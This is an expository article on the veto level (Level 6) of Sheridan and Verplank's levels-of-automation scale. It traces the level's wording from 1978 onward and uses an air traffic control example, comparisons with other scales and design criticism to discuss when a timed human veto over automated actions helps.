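# The veto level in Sheridan's levels of automation: when a computer acts unless a human stops it in time

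## What happens when a computer acts unless a human vetoes in time?

The veto level is Level 6 of a ten-level scale of automation. The computer chooses an action, tells a human what it is about to do, and waits for a limited time. It then acts unless the human has vetoed the action. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and William Verplank published the first version of the scale in 1978, in somewhat different words from those now in use.

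The scale belongs to the study of supervisory control, in which a human instructs and monitors a computer that controls a process, and intervenes when needed. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning the operation, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. A veto is a form of intervention that depends on earlier monitoring and diagnosis, because a supervisor who has noticed nothing wrong has no reason to object. Sheridan thought that even with these functions listed, the proper human role in each setting was still difficult to understand.

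### The ten levels

The usual modern reference for the scale is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. The scale had already appeared in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study of automation in American airspace. In the table below, the middle column paraphrases every level except Level 6. The right-hand column is an addition that follows from the wording of the levels. It gives the default, meaning what the system does if the human does nothing.

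| Level | What the computer does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human makes every decision and takes every action | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 (approval level) | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | No action |
| 6 (veto level) | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | The computer acts when the time runs out |
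| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it selects to do so | The computer acts |
| 10 (full automation) | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | The computer acts |

If the human does nothing, the computer takes no action at Level 5 but acts at Level 6. This default changes nowhere else on the scale. From Level 6 up, the levels differ mainly in what the human learns and when. Level 6 is the highest level at which the human learns of an action before it happens.

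The National Research Council described the levels as qualitative and relative, so the step from 5 to 6 need not be the same size as the step from 6 to 7. The scale also best fits the selection of decisions and actions, which is only part of a system's work. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it) and allowed each its own level within the same system. "A Level 6 system" is therefore shorthand for a system that selects its actions at Level 6. It may gather and analyse its data at a quite different level, which matters for the person holding the veto.

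### One conflict between two aircraft

As a hypothetical example from air traffic control, suppose that two aircraft are converging at the same altitude and will pass too close to each other in five minutes. A computer tracks both aircraft and can send instructions to their pilots by data link, a digital text channel.

The computer first compares possible manoeuvres, such as turning one aircraft or changing the altitude of the other, and selects a descent of 2,000 feet for the second aircraft. It then displays the proposed descent on the controller's screen with a thirty-second countdown.

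The veto window runs from the notice of an intended action to the last moment at which someone can stop it. This window can be shorter than the countdown. If a veto takes two seconds to reach the transmitter, the window closes with two seconds left on the clock. The controller may also have less than the full window to think, since finishing a radio call to another aircraft could use ten of the thirty seconds.

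Next the controller checks the proposal, which is where most of the difficulty lies. The controller has to judge whether the descent will separate the two aircraft, whether it will put the second one in the path of a third lower down, and whether the computer lacks some relevant information, such as a pilot's recent report of severe turbulence at the lower altitude. The National Research Council listed vulnerabilities of skilled controllers that closely match the demands of this task. Controllers can miss unexpected and infrequent events, perceive what they expect to perceive, and have trouble projecting complex paths through space and time or holding information in working memory. The Council also described controllers as strong at solving problems, especially those that call for creativity or knowledge from other areas, provided that they have accurate information that stays in view. A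 controller who has the turbulence report in mind is therefore well placed to catch the computer's mistake, while one who has to extrapolate three flight paths in fifteen seconds is much less so.

The controller's picture of the traffic may also come from automation. The National Research Council described filtering, in which a computer highlights the aircraft it has classed as relevant, greys out the rest or removes them from the display. If the filter has hidden the third aircraft, and the program that chose the descent relied on the same filter, the controller is checking the program's choice against a display with the same omission.

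Finally, the computer sends the descent instruction when the thirty seconds are up, unless a human has vetoed it.

After a veto, the two aircraft are still converging, and there is half a minute less to separate them. The wording of Level 6 does not specify what happens next. The computer might propose a second manoeuvre with a second countdown, or it might hand the problem to the controller. According to the National Research Council, a controller at Levels 2 to 4 can carry out the computer's advice manually, by radioing the instruction, or send it through the automation with a single input. At higher levels the manual option is not available. Designers of a system at the veto level must therefore decide separately how a controller who rejects the computer's plan can carry out a different one.

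The same proposed descent for the same two aircraft would be handled differently at other levels. At Level 4 the computer suggests the descent, and the controller may adopt it, choose a turn instead or ignore the advice. Nothing reaches the pilot until the controller acts. At Level 5 the controller presses a key to approve the descent, and the computer then transmits the instruction. At Level 7 the computer transmits the instruction and then tells the controller, by which time the pilot may already have begun the descent. At Level 10 the computer transmits the instruction and does not have to report anything. A controller who still has a radar display might notice the aircraft losing height, but has no part in the decision.

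Levels 5 and 6 can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because the controller may see the same proposal on the same screen with the same clock beside it. They differ in what happens when the controller doesn't respond. Silence counts as a refusal at level 5, where the computer needs approval to act, and as permission at level 6, where it acts unless vetoed in time. This is true whether the controller is silent because the proposal looks right, because another aircraft is calling, because the check is unfinished, or because the message never appeared.

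So when the controller is absent or overloaded, a good instruction goes unsent at the approval level and the aircraft keep converging, while a bad instruction goes out at the veto level. Which failure is worse depends on the situation. In this example, doing nothing leads to a dangerously close pass, so the approval level's default of sending nothing is hardly the cautious one.

### Veto, stop and undo

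The word "override" can refer to any of three human powers over a computer, and only the veto defines Level 6. A veto stops an action before the computer carries it out. If the controller vetoes the descent instruction, the pilot never receives it and the aircraft stays at its altitude.

A stop comes during execution. If a pilot has been told to descend 2,000 feet and has descended 800 when the controller orders the aircraft to level off, the aircraft is left at an altitude that neither the computer nor the controller chose. That altitude may be worse than either the starting or the final one. Stopping an action partway is safe only if the intermediate states are safe. The National Research Council also pointed out that a pilot may be unable to comply with an automated instruction or may follow it incorrectly, so the controller first has to find out what the aircraft is doing.

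An undo is a second action, taken after execution, that is meant to reverse the effects of the first. A controller can undo a descent by sending the aircraft back up, but this uses time and fuel, needs clear airspace above, and cannot reverse whatever happened on the way down. Some actions cannot be undone. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of design guidelines for NASA, reported that the manufacturer Douglas had refrained from fully automating any task on its MD-11 airliner that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its mission. The MD-11 was otherwise highly automated, detecting failures in its own subsystems and reconfiguring them without waiting for the crew.

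Level 7 with a good undo function may give the human nearly as much control as Level 6 when an action is easy to reverse. If the action is irreversible, the human can stop it only before the veto window closes.

### Consent, exception and the human on the loop

In aviation terms, the approval level is a form of management by consent, and the veto level is a form of management by exception. Under management by consent, as Billings defined it, automation pursues the goals its manager has given it but needs the manager's consent before each phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. Under management by exception, the automation can perform every action the mission requires and does so unless the pilot takes exception.

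Billings thought that requiring consent could have important advantages, because it keeps pilots involved and aware of what the system is about to do and gives them a chance to object. But he insisted that the consent be informed, and he called for more research on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. His caution is fair, because requiring approval isn't always safe. If a pilot presses the key every time without reading the message, the system is close to fully automated, except that it waits for the keypress.

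Management by exception is a much older and broader idea than the veto level. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods's 1999 study of future air traffic control, traced it to writers on factory management in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that managers should receive only condensed reports, which an assistant had already searched for unusually good and bad results. When engineers applied the idea to human-machine systems in the 1970s, they gave the assistant's job to the computer. Management by exception doesn't require the system to announce each action in advance. In Billings's account, an airliner's flight management system can fly an entire mission from instructions the crew entered beforehand, and the crew steps in when the plan has to change. The veto level adds a notice for each action and a deadline for objecting.

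Dekker and Woods gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers a series of simulated incidents under proposed rules that left aircraft largely to manage their own separation. Controllers who intervened early found it difficult to justify the interruption and handle the extra workload. Those who waited had to take over when the situation might already be deteriorating. Dekker and Woods also criticised the list of ten levels for not specifying how a human should decide when to intervene. At the veto level, the notice removes part of that difficulty, since the controller has a definite proposal to judge and need not guess what the automation will do. But the controller can't wait past the deadline for better evidence, because one who is still unsure when the window closes has in effect agreed.

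The phrase "human on the loop", familiar from debates about autonomous weapons, usually refers to a person who watches a system act and can step in. "Human in the loop" usually means that the system cannot act without the person, as at the approval level. The veto level puts a human on the loop, but so does a system that gives no advance notice and has only a shutdown switch. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "human on the loop" alone whether the person learns of each action before it happens, or how long before.

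### When a veto makes a difference

The veto level is four levels below full automation on Sheridan's scale, but the two can lead to the same actions. If the controller never vetoes anything, the aircraft receive the same instructions a computer working alone would have sent, only thirty seconds later. The veto level therefore differs from full automation in practice only if the human's presence changes which actions the computer carries out, and for the better.

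The test can be pictured as running the same hundred conflicts twice, once with a controller who can veto the computer's instructions and once without. Suppose the computer chooses badly in four of them. Without a controller, it sends all hundred instructions, including the four bad ones. A controller who vetoes three of the bad instructions and no good ones improves the outcome if a safe alternative follows each veto. If a controller instead blocks one bad instruction and ten good ones, whether the outcome is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

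People easily forget the second half of the test because they tend to count every intervention as a sign of control. The first half can fail even when people have full authority to intervene. Dekker and Woods cited a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the process was doing and could not tell how a manual correction would interact with the automatic one. The supervisors often left anomalies to escalate.

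A person can be useful without vetoing anything, so the test can be too narrow when applied to a single decision. A controller who reads every notice may keep better situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and may cope better when the computer fails. Over months of operation, the test captures this benefit because it shows up in what the aircraft do. A human whose presence never changes anything still fails the test. Billings gave a practical reason for being strict: pilots resent tasks that exist merely to confirm that they are still in the cockpit, and they find ways around them.

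The number of vetoes is not enough to show whether a system passes. A year without vetoes could mean that the computer made no mistakes or that the controller missed them all. To find out which, someone has to review the actions that went ahead and count how many were wrong.

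## How has the definition changed since 1978?

The ten levels first appeared in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report reviewing ways for people to control remote vehicles that search the seabed, handle tools and recover objects. The scale takes up one table in the 188-page report. At level 6, the human had ample time to stop the computer. By 1992 Sheridan had changed this to a limited time. Other authors have since drawn up their own scales, which put the veto at a different level or attach different conditions to it.

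### Why undersea vehicles needed a scale

The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work on supervisory control, according to a report by the Naval Ocean Systems Center, which was developing a computer-assisted arm for a free-swimming submersible. Divers were close to the limits of depth and skill, and the death rate among commercial divers in the North Sea was alarming. Crewed submersibles were expensive because they needed pressure hulls and life support. An unmanned vehicle avoided both problems, but its operator had to see through murky water, work with arms much clumsier than human hands and cope with communication delays.

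Nobody could yet build an underwater robot to do one-off jobs by itself, so Sheridan's group at MIT proposed adding a modest amount of computing to the vehicle and leaving the planning and the larger decisions to the operator. The computer would control the arm for short periods under restricted conditions, while the operator watched and stepped in from time to time. Such a system was neither manual nor automatic. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank had proposed the levels to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not.

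T. L. Brooks was building one such system, SUPERMAN, for his thesis in the same laboratory. The operator taught the arm a job by pressing buttons and moving a control stick, and the computer carried it out. To take a nut off a bolt, for example, the arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm repeated the cycle. The operator could halt everything with a stop button, or take over by pulling on the control stick.

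These were stops rather than vetoes, because the operator had chosen the actions in advance. One SUPERMAN command came closer to a veto. At certain points in a program, the computer went to the step the operator had set beforehand unless the operator pressed a different button while the program was running. As at Level 6, the default went ahead if the operator did nothing, but the computer gave no notice and had not chosen the step.

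Sheridan and Verplank's table put the human's functions in one column and the computer's in another, and joined them with arrows. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists the functions as "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells". These verbs make neighbouring levels easy to compare. For example, "tells" comes before "starts" at Level 6 and after it at Level 7. Later versions of the scale have one line per level and no columns, so readers have to work out the sequence themselves.

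Level 1 has changed as well. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) paraphrases the 1978 version as the human doing everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. That makes sense for an operator on a ship, who cannot reach the seabed and needs a machine to move the arm, however little it helps with the thinking. By 1992, Level 1 meant that the computer offers no assistance, which suits a cockpit or a control room better.

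### From "plenty of time" to "a restricted time"

Later writers usually quote the 1978 version of Level 6 as saying that the computer selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The current wording, "restricted time to veto", was in print by 1992. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003), in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, reproduce it from Sheridan's 1992 book, *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*. It therefore appeared six years before the National Research Council's volume on air traffic control and eight years before the paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which writers often cite as its source.

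Sheridan may have made the change only shortly before 1992. *Computer Control Choices Exercise*, a teaching page on ComputingCases.org, reproduces a list of levels from *Safeware* (1995), a book by the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson. The page traces the list to a paper Sheridan published in 1989. In the list, the computer implements an action "if not stopped in time", which is closer to the 1978 wording than to the 1992 wording. This is weak evidence, since Leveson may have chosen the words herself.

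Thirty seconds can be both "plenty of time" and a "restricted time", but the two phrases set different conditions. Whether a person has plenty of time depends on the person and the task. If air traffic controllers typically need forty seconds to check a proposed descent, a system with a thirty-second countdown doesn't meet Level 6 as Sheridan and Verplank first described it. The same system would qualify under the later wording, even with a two-second countdown, because any countdown restricts the time.

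The later definition is easier to apply because a designer can check whether a system meets it by looking at the software's settings. Applying the earlier one requires measuring how long people take to understand a proposal and object to it. The later definition is also more explicit about the deadline, which is real in air traffic control, but it includes systems whose veto window is too short for anyone to use.

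The 1978 phrase has weaknesses too. It leaves open whether the person who must have plenty of time is an expert with nothing else to do or a tired operator watching six vehicles. Plenty of time also doesn't help someone who lacks the information to judge the proposal. And "to stop it" could include stopping an action already under way, a reading that the later words "before automatic execution" rule out.

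However, the current wording omits a useful detail from the 1978 version, that the computer informs the human. It mentions only the time allowed for a veto, so readers have to infer that the computer gives notice. Sheridan's 1992 list makes this easier to infer because its middle levels form one long sentence, in which the human can veto at Level 6 what the computer suggests at Level 4. Quoting Level 6 alone removes that context, and the human cannot use the time for a veto without notice.

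*Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), a study of how self-driving cars explain their actions to drivers, misdescribes Level 6. It says that at Levels 4, 5 and 6 the automation executes its suggestion only if the user approves. At Level 6, the automation actually proceeds unless the user stops it in time.

A reference to time can also make a tool that needs approval look like one that acts unless vetoed. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) sorts data-analysis tools by the ten levels and finds only five of the levels in use. It describes a tool that proposes to merge or split groups of documents, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and makes the change if the user clicks to accept. If that click is necessary, the tool works by approval, however long the user has to decide.

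The current wording has spread furthest in aviation. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, describes Level 6 as "a restricted time for human veto prior to automatic execution". When the article was written, decision aids at Levels 2 to 5 were starting to appear on air traffic controllers' workstations, so the veto level was the next step up.

### The veto level in other scales

Two of the nine levels in Leveson's list depend on whether someone stops the computer in time. At her Level 5, which corresponds to Sheridan's Level 6, the computer suggests an action, informs the operator and implements the action if nobody stops it. At her Level 6, the computer selects an action and implements it if nobody stops it, and informs the operator afterwards. This second arrangement is odd because the operator can stop an action only by noticing independently that it is coming. That might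 be possible for someone watching a slow industrial process on a good display, but it is much less likely when the action is a message that takes a fraction of a second to send.

Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, used a shorter scale with a "monitored" level, at which the system carries out its decision unless the operator vetoes it. She and Esin Kiris later included a version of it in an experiment. The word "monitored" emphasizes the operator's work between vetoes, which takes up nearly all of the time.

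By contrast, the ten-level taxonomy that Endsley developed with David Kaber divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigns each part to the human, the computer or both. It does not include time. At the level called "supervisory control", the computer generates, selects and implements its own actions while a human helps to monitor, and the classification is the same whether the computer acts at once or waits a minute for objections. The taxonomy therefore does not show whether the human can prevent a particular action.

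British researchers came to the veto through a different problem, how to protect a pilot who cannot respond. A fast-jet pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (Taylor, Brown and Dickson, 2002) describes earlier proposals for a "safety net" that would take control of the aircraft until the pilot recovered. Pilots accepted the idea cautiously but worried about its reliability, and overriding a pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". The Cognitive Cockpit project, funded by the Ministry of Defence, therefore looked for adjustable levels of automation that would leave the pilot in charge while the computer took over agreed tasks. The project's Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT) scale includes a level at which the computer acts unless the pilot revokes the action.

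If a pilot blacks out in a dive, a recovery system that acts unless the pilot objects will pull the aircraft out, while one that waits for approval will do nothing. A conscious pilot who is diving on purpose can still cancel the recovery. The word "revoke" also fits a pilot who agreed to a plan before take-off and now withdraws part of that agreement. That pilot already knows what the computer is likely to propose, whereas someone with only a veto may be seeing the proposal for the first time.

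The most detailed treatment of the veto window came from NASA, where Proud and his colleagues were working on SMART, a prototype program for replanning spacecraft flights. They argued for handing more decisions to computers because some choices that protect a crew have to be made in a split second, and because NASA wanted to be able to launch an uncrewed rescue vehicle. They noticed that Levels 2 to 4 of Sheridan's list concern who makes a decision, while Levels 5 to 9 concern how the system carries it out, so they separated the two. Their scale has four columns (observe, orient, decide and act), borrowed from the American military theorist John Boyd, with eight levels in each. The veto appears only in the "act" column.

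The veto level appears there twice. At Level 4 the human has a preset time in which to veto, and at Level 5 the time depends on context. In the example of the two converging aircraft, a preset window might be thirty seconds for every proposal, while a context-dependent window might be two minutes when the aircraft are far apart and ten seconds when they are close. Controllers can get used to a preset window and plan their other work around it, but it will sometimes expire while there is still time to think and at other times delay urgent action. A context-dependent window avoids both problems, but controllers may not know in advance how long they will have, and they get the least time in the most urgent cases.

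Proud and colleagues rank the context-dependent window as the more autonomous of the two, probably because the computer then influences how long the human has to object as well as what there is to object to. Their phrase does not specify which part of the context determines the window. It could be how long a person needs to judge the proposal, which would bring back something like the "plenty of time" of 1978, or how long the spacecraft can safely wait. If the person needs longer than the spacecraft can safely wait, no window satisfies both.

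At Levels 6 and 7 of the NASA scale's "act" column, the computer executes automatically but allows an override afterwards. Sheridan's list has no such provision, so the NASA scale may better suit an engineer describing a system whose actions are easy to undo.

One result of all this rewriting is that "Level 6" has no fixed meaning unless the speaker names the scale.

| Scale | Levels | Where the timed veto appears | What Level 6 means |
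|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan (1992) | 10 | Level 6 | The computer acts unless the human vetoes in a restricted time |
| Leveson (1995) | 9 | Level 5, with notice | The computer acts if nobody stops it in time, then informs the operator |
| Endsley and Kaber | 10 | Nowhere in the grid | Human and computer generate and select options together; the computer implements |
| NASA, "act" column (2003) | 8 | Levels 4 and 5 | The computer acts, informs the human and allows an override afterwards |

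### What a single line leaves out

Critics of the scale object that a number and a short phrase leave out most of what a designer needs to know. Two systems at the approval level can require very different actions from people. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software could pause a treatment with a message such as "Malfunction 54" and let the operator continue by pressing a single key. The US Food and Drug Administration later required the machine to suspend treatment after any error until the operator had retyped all the treatment data. Both versions waited for a human before continuing, so they could be rated at the same level. But an operator can press one key out of habit, while retyping everything gives them at least some chance of noticing a mistake.

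The description of Level 6, the veto level, covers only the last moment of the human's work, when they may veto the computer's action. Kaber and Endsley use the term "passive information processor" for someone who observes the actions of a computer or another operator and accepts or rejects them. To do this well, people have to understand why the other party acted as it did, without the close knowledge of the process that comes from controlling it. When they have to intervene, they need practical skills that may have faded.

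Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the scale's single line from human control to computer control wrongly implies that more of one means less of the other. He proposes separate axes for the degree of automation and the degree of human control, and wants most designers to aim high on both. A modern camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. He accepts that some devices, such as airbags and pacemakers, have to act too fast for anyone to intervene, and that these need especially careful testing.

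Systems at Level 6 can score differently on his two axes. One veto system might show the controller the predicted paths of all nearby aircraft, suggest alternatives and let the controller edit the instruction. Another might show a line of text and a cancel button. Both act when the time runs out, but the first gives the controller far more control. The axes are less helpful for separating Levels 5 and 6, because a high score for human control doesn't show whether the system acts if the human stays silent, which a designer also needs to know.

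Shneiderman also reads the ten levels as implying that full automation is the goal. Sheridan and Verplank drew up the list to show how much lay between manual and automatic control, which makes that reading harder to accept, but people have certainly treated levels as steps toward full automation. A 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the American military, found the levels attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning the development of autonomous systems. Shneiderman sees the same thinking in the six levels of driving automation adopted by the Society of Automotive Engineers. None of those six is a veto level. They grade how much of the driving the car does, so they could not distinguish a car that announces a lane change and waits for objections from one that simply changes lanes.

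Another criticism concerns evidence. If the levels formed a useful scale, people's performance should change in a regular way from one level to the next. Kaber and Endsley tested their own ten levels on thirty university students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. The students eliminated the most boxes at Levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped to carry out actions but people made the plans. They eliminated fewer at Levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, where people and the computer generated plans together. It made no significant difference whether a person or the computer made the final selection. Performance in this experiment depended on which part of the task the computer took over, and did not consistently improve or worsen as the level number rose.

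Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, go further and suggest that designers might abandon levels altogether. They found that only four of the eighteen experiments in a meta-analysis had used participants other than students. They added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator to these four. Routine performance was better with a higher degree of automation in one of the five studies, worse in another and not consistently different in the other three. They conceded that the levels might predict performance in simple laboratory tasks. Five studies are a small basis for a general verdict, and Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about the ranking method they took from the meta-analysis. But their result undercuts any confident claim that moving a complex system from Level 5 to Level 6 will have a known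 effect on its operators.

They also report that several airlines had written policies defining levels of automation for their pilots. The airlines dropped these rigid definitions when they found that pilots switch autopilots, automatic throttles and flight management systems on and off in combinations that do not fit a single ordered scale. The same source describes a 2014 workshop on oil drilling where a software architect from Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

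The airlines' objection is stronger against assigning one level to a whole cockpit than against assigning a level to a single action, such as sending one instruction to one aircraft. For a single action, a designer can still establish whether the system will act if nobody responds, and at the veto level it will. That description can be useful even if it doesn't predict how well people will perform.

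### Sheridan's replies

Sheridan made only modest claims for the scale. In 2000 he commented that readers had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected", which Shneiderman quotes as a sign of concern. Sheridan also compared designers to bridge builders, who must start with subjective intuitions before they can use formal and objective methods. Jamieson and Skraaning cite the comparison with approval, even though they want to abandon the levels. On this view, a list of levels belongs to the early stage of a design, when engineers are still asking what arrangements are possible.

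In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan answered the complaint that the scale gave no guidance on its use in system design. He wrote that such guidance "was never intended in the original paper". He added that a taxonomy of levels could take many forms, and the variety of scales since then supports this.

This is a fair defence of the 1978 table, whose purpose was to show that automation comes in degrees. It is less convincing for what came later, because the 2000 paper, which Sheridan co-wrote, used the same ten levels to advise designers on when a high level is acceptable. Readers then had good reason to treat the levels as a design aid, but they were working with the newer wording of Level 6, which is less helpful for that purpose. It lets a designer pick any number as the restricted time, whereas giving people plenty of time requires finding out how much they need.

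## When did the 2000 paper consider this level justified?

In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues counted Level 6 as a high level of automation because it gives the computer autonomy over its decisions. They accepted high levels for decisions when little is at risk, when a human could not respond in time, or when the risk is high but no human will have to take over if the automation fails. These are good reasons for letting a computer act without approval but much weaker reasons for adding a veto, which is worth having only if a human has the time to use it and is ready to do so.

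### Four functions and one scale

The example of the two converging aircraft includes all four of the paper's functions. The computer acquires information when it tracks the aircraft by radar, and analyses that information when it projects their paths and works out how close they will come. It decides when it selects the descent, and acts when it transmits the instruction.

Two years earlier, the National Research Council had used three scales, with a single scale for acquiring and analyzing information. That scale rated a system by six features, including whether the computer filters data, combines them into more useful measures (such as the time until two aircraft meet), cross-checks its sensors and shows a confidence level for its estimates. The scale for carrying out an action had only two levels, manual and automatic.

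The ten levels fit decision-making best because they mainly describe how options are narrowed down and who has the final word. It would be odd to speak of approving or vetoing a radar reading, since it is not a proposal.

Choosing Level 6 for deciding also determines how the action is carried out, but the designer can still choose how the system handles information, and can use that choice to help the person with the veto. For example, if the display marks the computer's estimate of how fast the second aircraft can descend as uncertain, the controller knows which part of the proposal to check first.

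### How a designer chooses a level

In the paper's procedure, a designer decides which functions to automate, picks a provisional level for each, and asks how those levels would affect the people involved. Parasuraman and colleagues used four such effects as their primary criteria: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (failing to check automation because it usually works) and loss of skill. If the provisional level does badly on these, the designer tries another. The designer then applies secondary criteria, which include the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions and actions. A companion article by Parasuraman, *Designing automation for human use* (online since 2010), adds ease of systems integration to the secondary criteria.

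The veto level gets a mixed result on the primary criteria. It saves the controller the work of finding a manoeuvre, but the controller has to check each proposal before a deadline. A controller who no longer chooses the manoeuvres may lose track of why each aircraft is where it is. After several hundred sound proposals, reading the next one carefully will seem like wasted effort. The National Research Council also expected people to lose the manual skills that automation had replaced, and so to react more slowly in an emergency that required them.

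Researchers still widely accept this general pattern. Johnson (2025), in a conference paper on industrial systems, summarises earlier work as showing that more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but worsens situation awareness and recovery from failure. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt such predictions partly because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They would rather study complex systems directly and draw design principles from what they observe. If they are right, designers can still use the four criteria as a list of things to measure in a trial, but not to predict the result.

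Reliability is hard to establish too. The National Research Council warned against trusting a single figure such as 0.997, partly because the uncertainty around a number so close to 1 tends to be large. Analysts also can't list every way a system might fail. The Council gave the example of a construction worker who cut the power to New York's radar approach control centre with a backhoe.

A veto seems to ease this problem because a wrong action then requires both the computer and the human to fail. Engineers would join these two failures with an "and" in a fault tree, a diagram of how a system could fail. The Council noted that parts of a system joined in this way are far more robust than those where any one failure is enough. The benefit is smaller if the two failures have a common cause, such as a filter that hides an aircraft from both the computer and the controller.

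### The three cases, with a veto added

The National Research Council gave handing an aircraft over to the next controller as an example of a low-risk decision, because the consequences are easy to predict. An instruction to a pilot is riskier, because the pilot may not carry it out as intended. Automating the handovers leaves the controller more time for the instructions. If the controller has a veto, some of that time goes to checking a notice for every handover. Ignoring the notices may be sensible because little is at risk, but the system then works much as it would at Level 7. The veto would still be useful occasionally, such as when a colleague has just phoned to say that the next sector is overloaded.

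Some decisions must be made faster than a human can make them. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, shuts the reactor down when certain measurements pass their limits, without waiting for an operator. Automatic ground collision avoidance and last-second decisions to abandon a takeoff are similarly urgent. But a human who has no time to approve an action usually has no time to veto it either. The need for speed therefore supports a veto only where approving would take longer than objecting, or where the human may be unable to respond at all, as when a pilot is unconscious.

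Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high automation even for high-risk decisions if nobody would have to step in when it failed. They added in a footnote that a fully automated system must handle unexpected faults and events without human help, as well as the errors its designers already know about. The severed power supply is the kind of event that makes this condition hard to meet, and perhaps the kind they had in mind.

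A system that doesn't need a human to step in doesn't need a veto to be safe, though people may want one for other reasons. If a human has to be ready to step in, this justification for high automation no longer applies. So a designer can't justify high automation by saying no human is needed and also rely on a human veto to handle what the computer can't.

All three cases therefore support Level 6 and above as a group, and none gives much reason to prefer Level 6 to Level 7 or 10. The case for a veto is strongest when there is enough time to check a proposal, the human sometimes knows something the computer doesn't, and doing nothing is dangerous enough that the system shouldn't have to wait for an answer. The three cases leave this situation out. The converging aircraft fit it fairly well, but the risk is also high, and a controller must be ready to take over.

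### Does a veto require the same readiness as a takeover?

Parasuraman and colleagues doubted that high levels of decision automation were suitable wherever a human had to be ready to take over, because they expected such automation to weaken the awareness and skills needed to do so. A veto also requires a human who is ready to intervene, so Level 6 might weaken the safeguard it relies on. How serious this is depends on whether vetoing one action is as demanding as taking over the whole task.

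In one respect, vetoing is clearly easier than taking over. To veto the descent, the controller has to see that it is wrong and press a key in time, whereas taking over also involves finding a better manoeuvre, giving the instruction and managing the traffic from then on. A controller who is out of practice could still veto. The National Research Council recommended that recovery from failure should not depend on skills that are likely to fade, and a veto comes closer to meeting this recommendation than a return to manual control does.

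But complacency is probably a greater danger for vetoes. When a computer breaks down completely, the screen may go blank or an alarm may sound, so the controller at least knows something has happened. A wrong proposal appears in the same format as a right one, with the same countdown, so the controller has to look for the mistake. In experiments on recovery from failure, the automation often stops working and people have to resume the task, so the results apply more to takeovers than to vetoes.

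A controller who vetoes the descent may also have to take over, since the two aircraft are still converging. One of Dekker and Woods's simulated incidents shows how hard that can be. An aircraft lost its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting, shortly after it began to climb near another stream of traffic. Four controllers, a pilot and a dispatcher discussed what to do, using a static picture of the radar display.

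One controller suggested taking control of all the incoming aircraft, but another said this would be "a mad scramble". They considered asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre in advance, but the messages would have swamped a busy controller. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft might have made matters worse, because nobody could be sure what the aircraft behind those would do. A general warning would have been of little use unless they knew where the silent aircraft was going. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

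The participants knew from the start that something was wrong and had no strict time limit, but they had difficulty working out what to do. This small exploratory study did not test vetoes, so it can't show how often a veto would lead to the same difficulty. But Dekker and Woods drew a conclusion that also applies to vetoes: a controller may be able to say what is wrong with a machine's decision but have no way to influence it except by taking over manually.

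Vetoing is much less demanding than taking over if the situation is safe once the action has been stopped. If a controller vetoes a handover, for example, the aircraft stays with that controller for the time being. If the danger continues after the veto, the controller needs nearly everything that a takeover requires, and has less time because the veto window has used some of it. A designer can help by having the computer prepare a second plan before the controller rejects the first, but only if the second plan doesn't rest on the same mistake.

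In 1998, the National Research Council recommended that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, a computer should go no further than suggesting one preferred option, which is Level 4. It allowed higher levels only if the design prevented the loss of vigilance, situation awareness, skills and teamwork, countered complacency, allowed recovery from failure, and provided a way to resolve the conflict if aircraft did come too close. A veto by itself meets none of these conditions, and it works well only if most of them have already been met by other means.

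### A deliberate act as an error trap

For risky decisions, Parasuraman and colleagues proposed instead that the computer could choose the action but a human should carry it out by a deliberate act. They thought of this act as an error trap, a last chance for someone to notice a mistake before it took effect.

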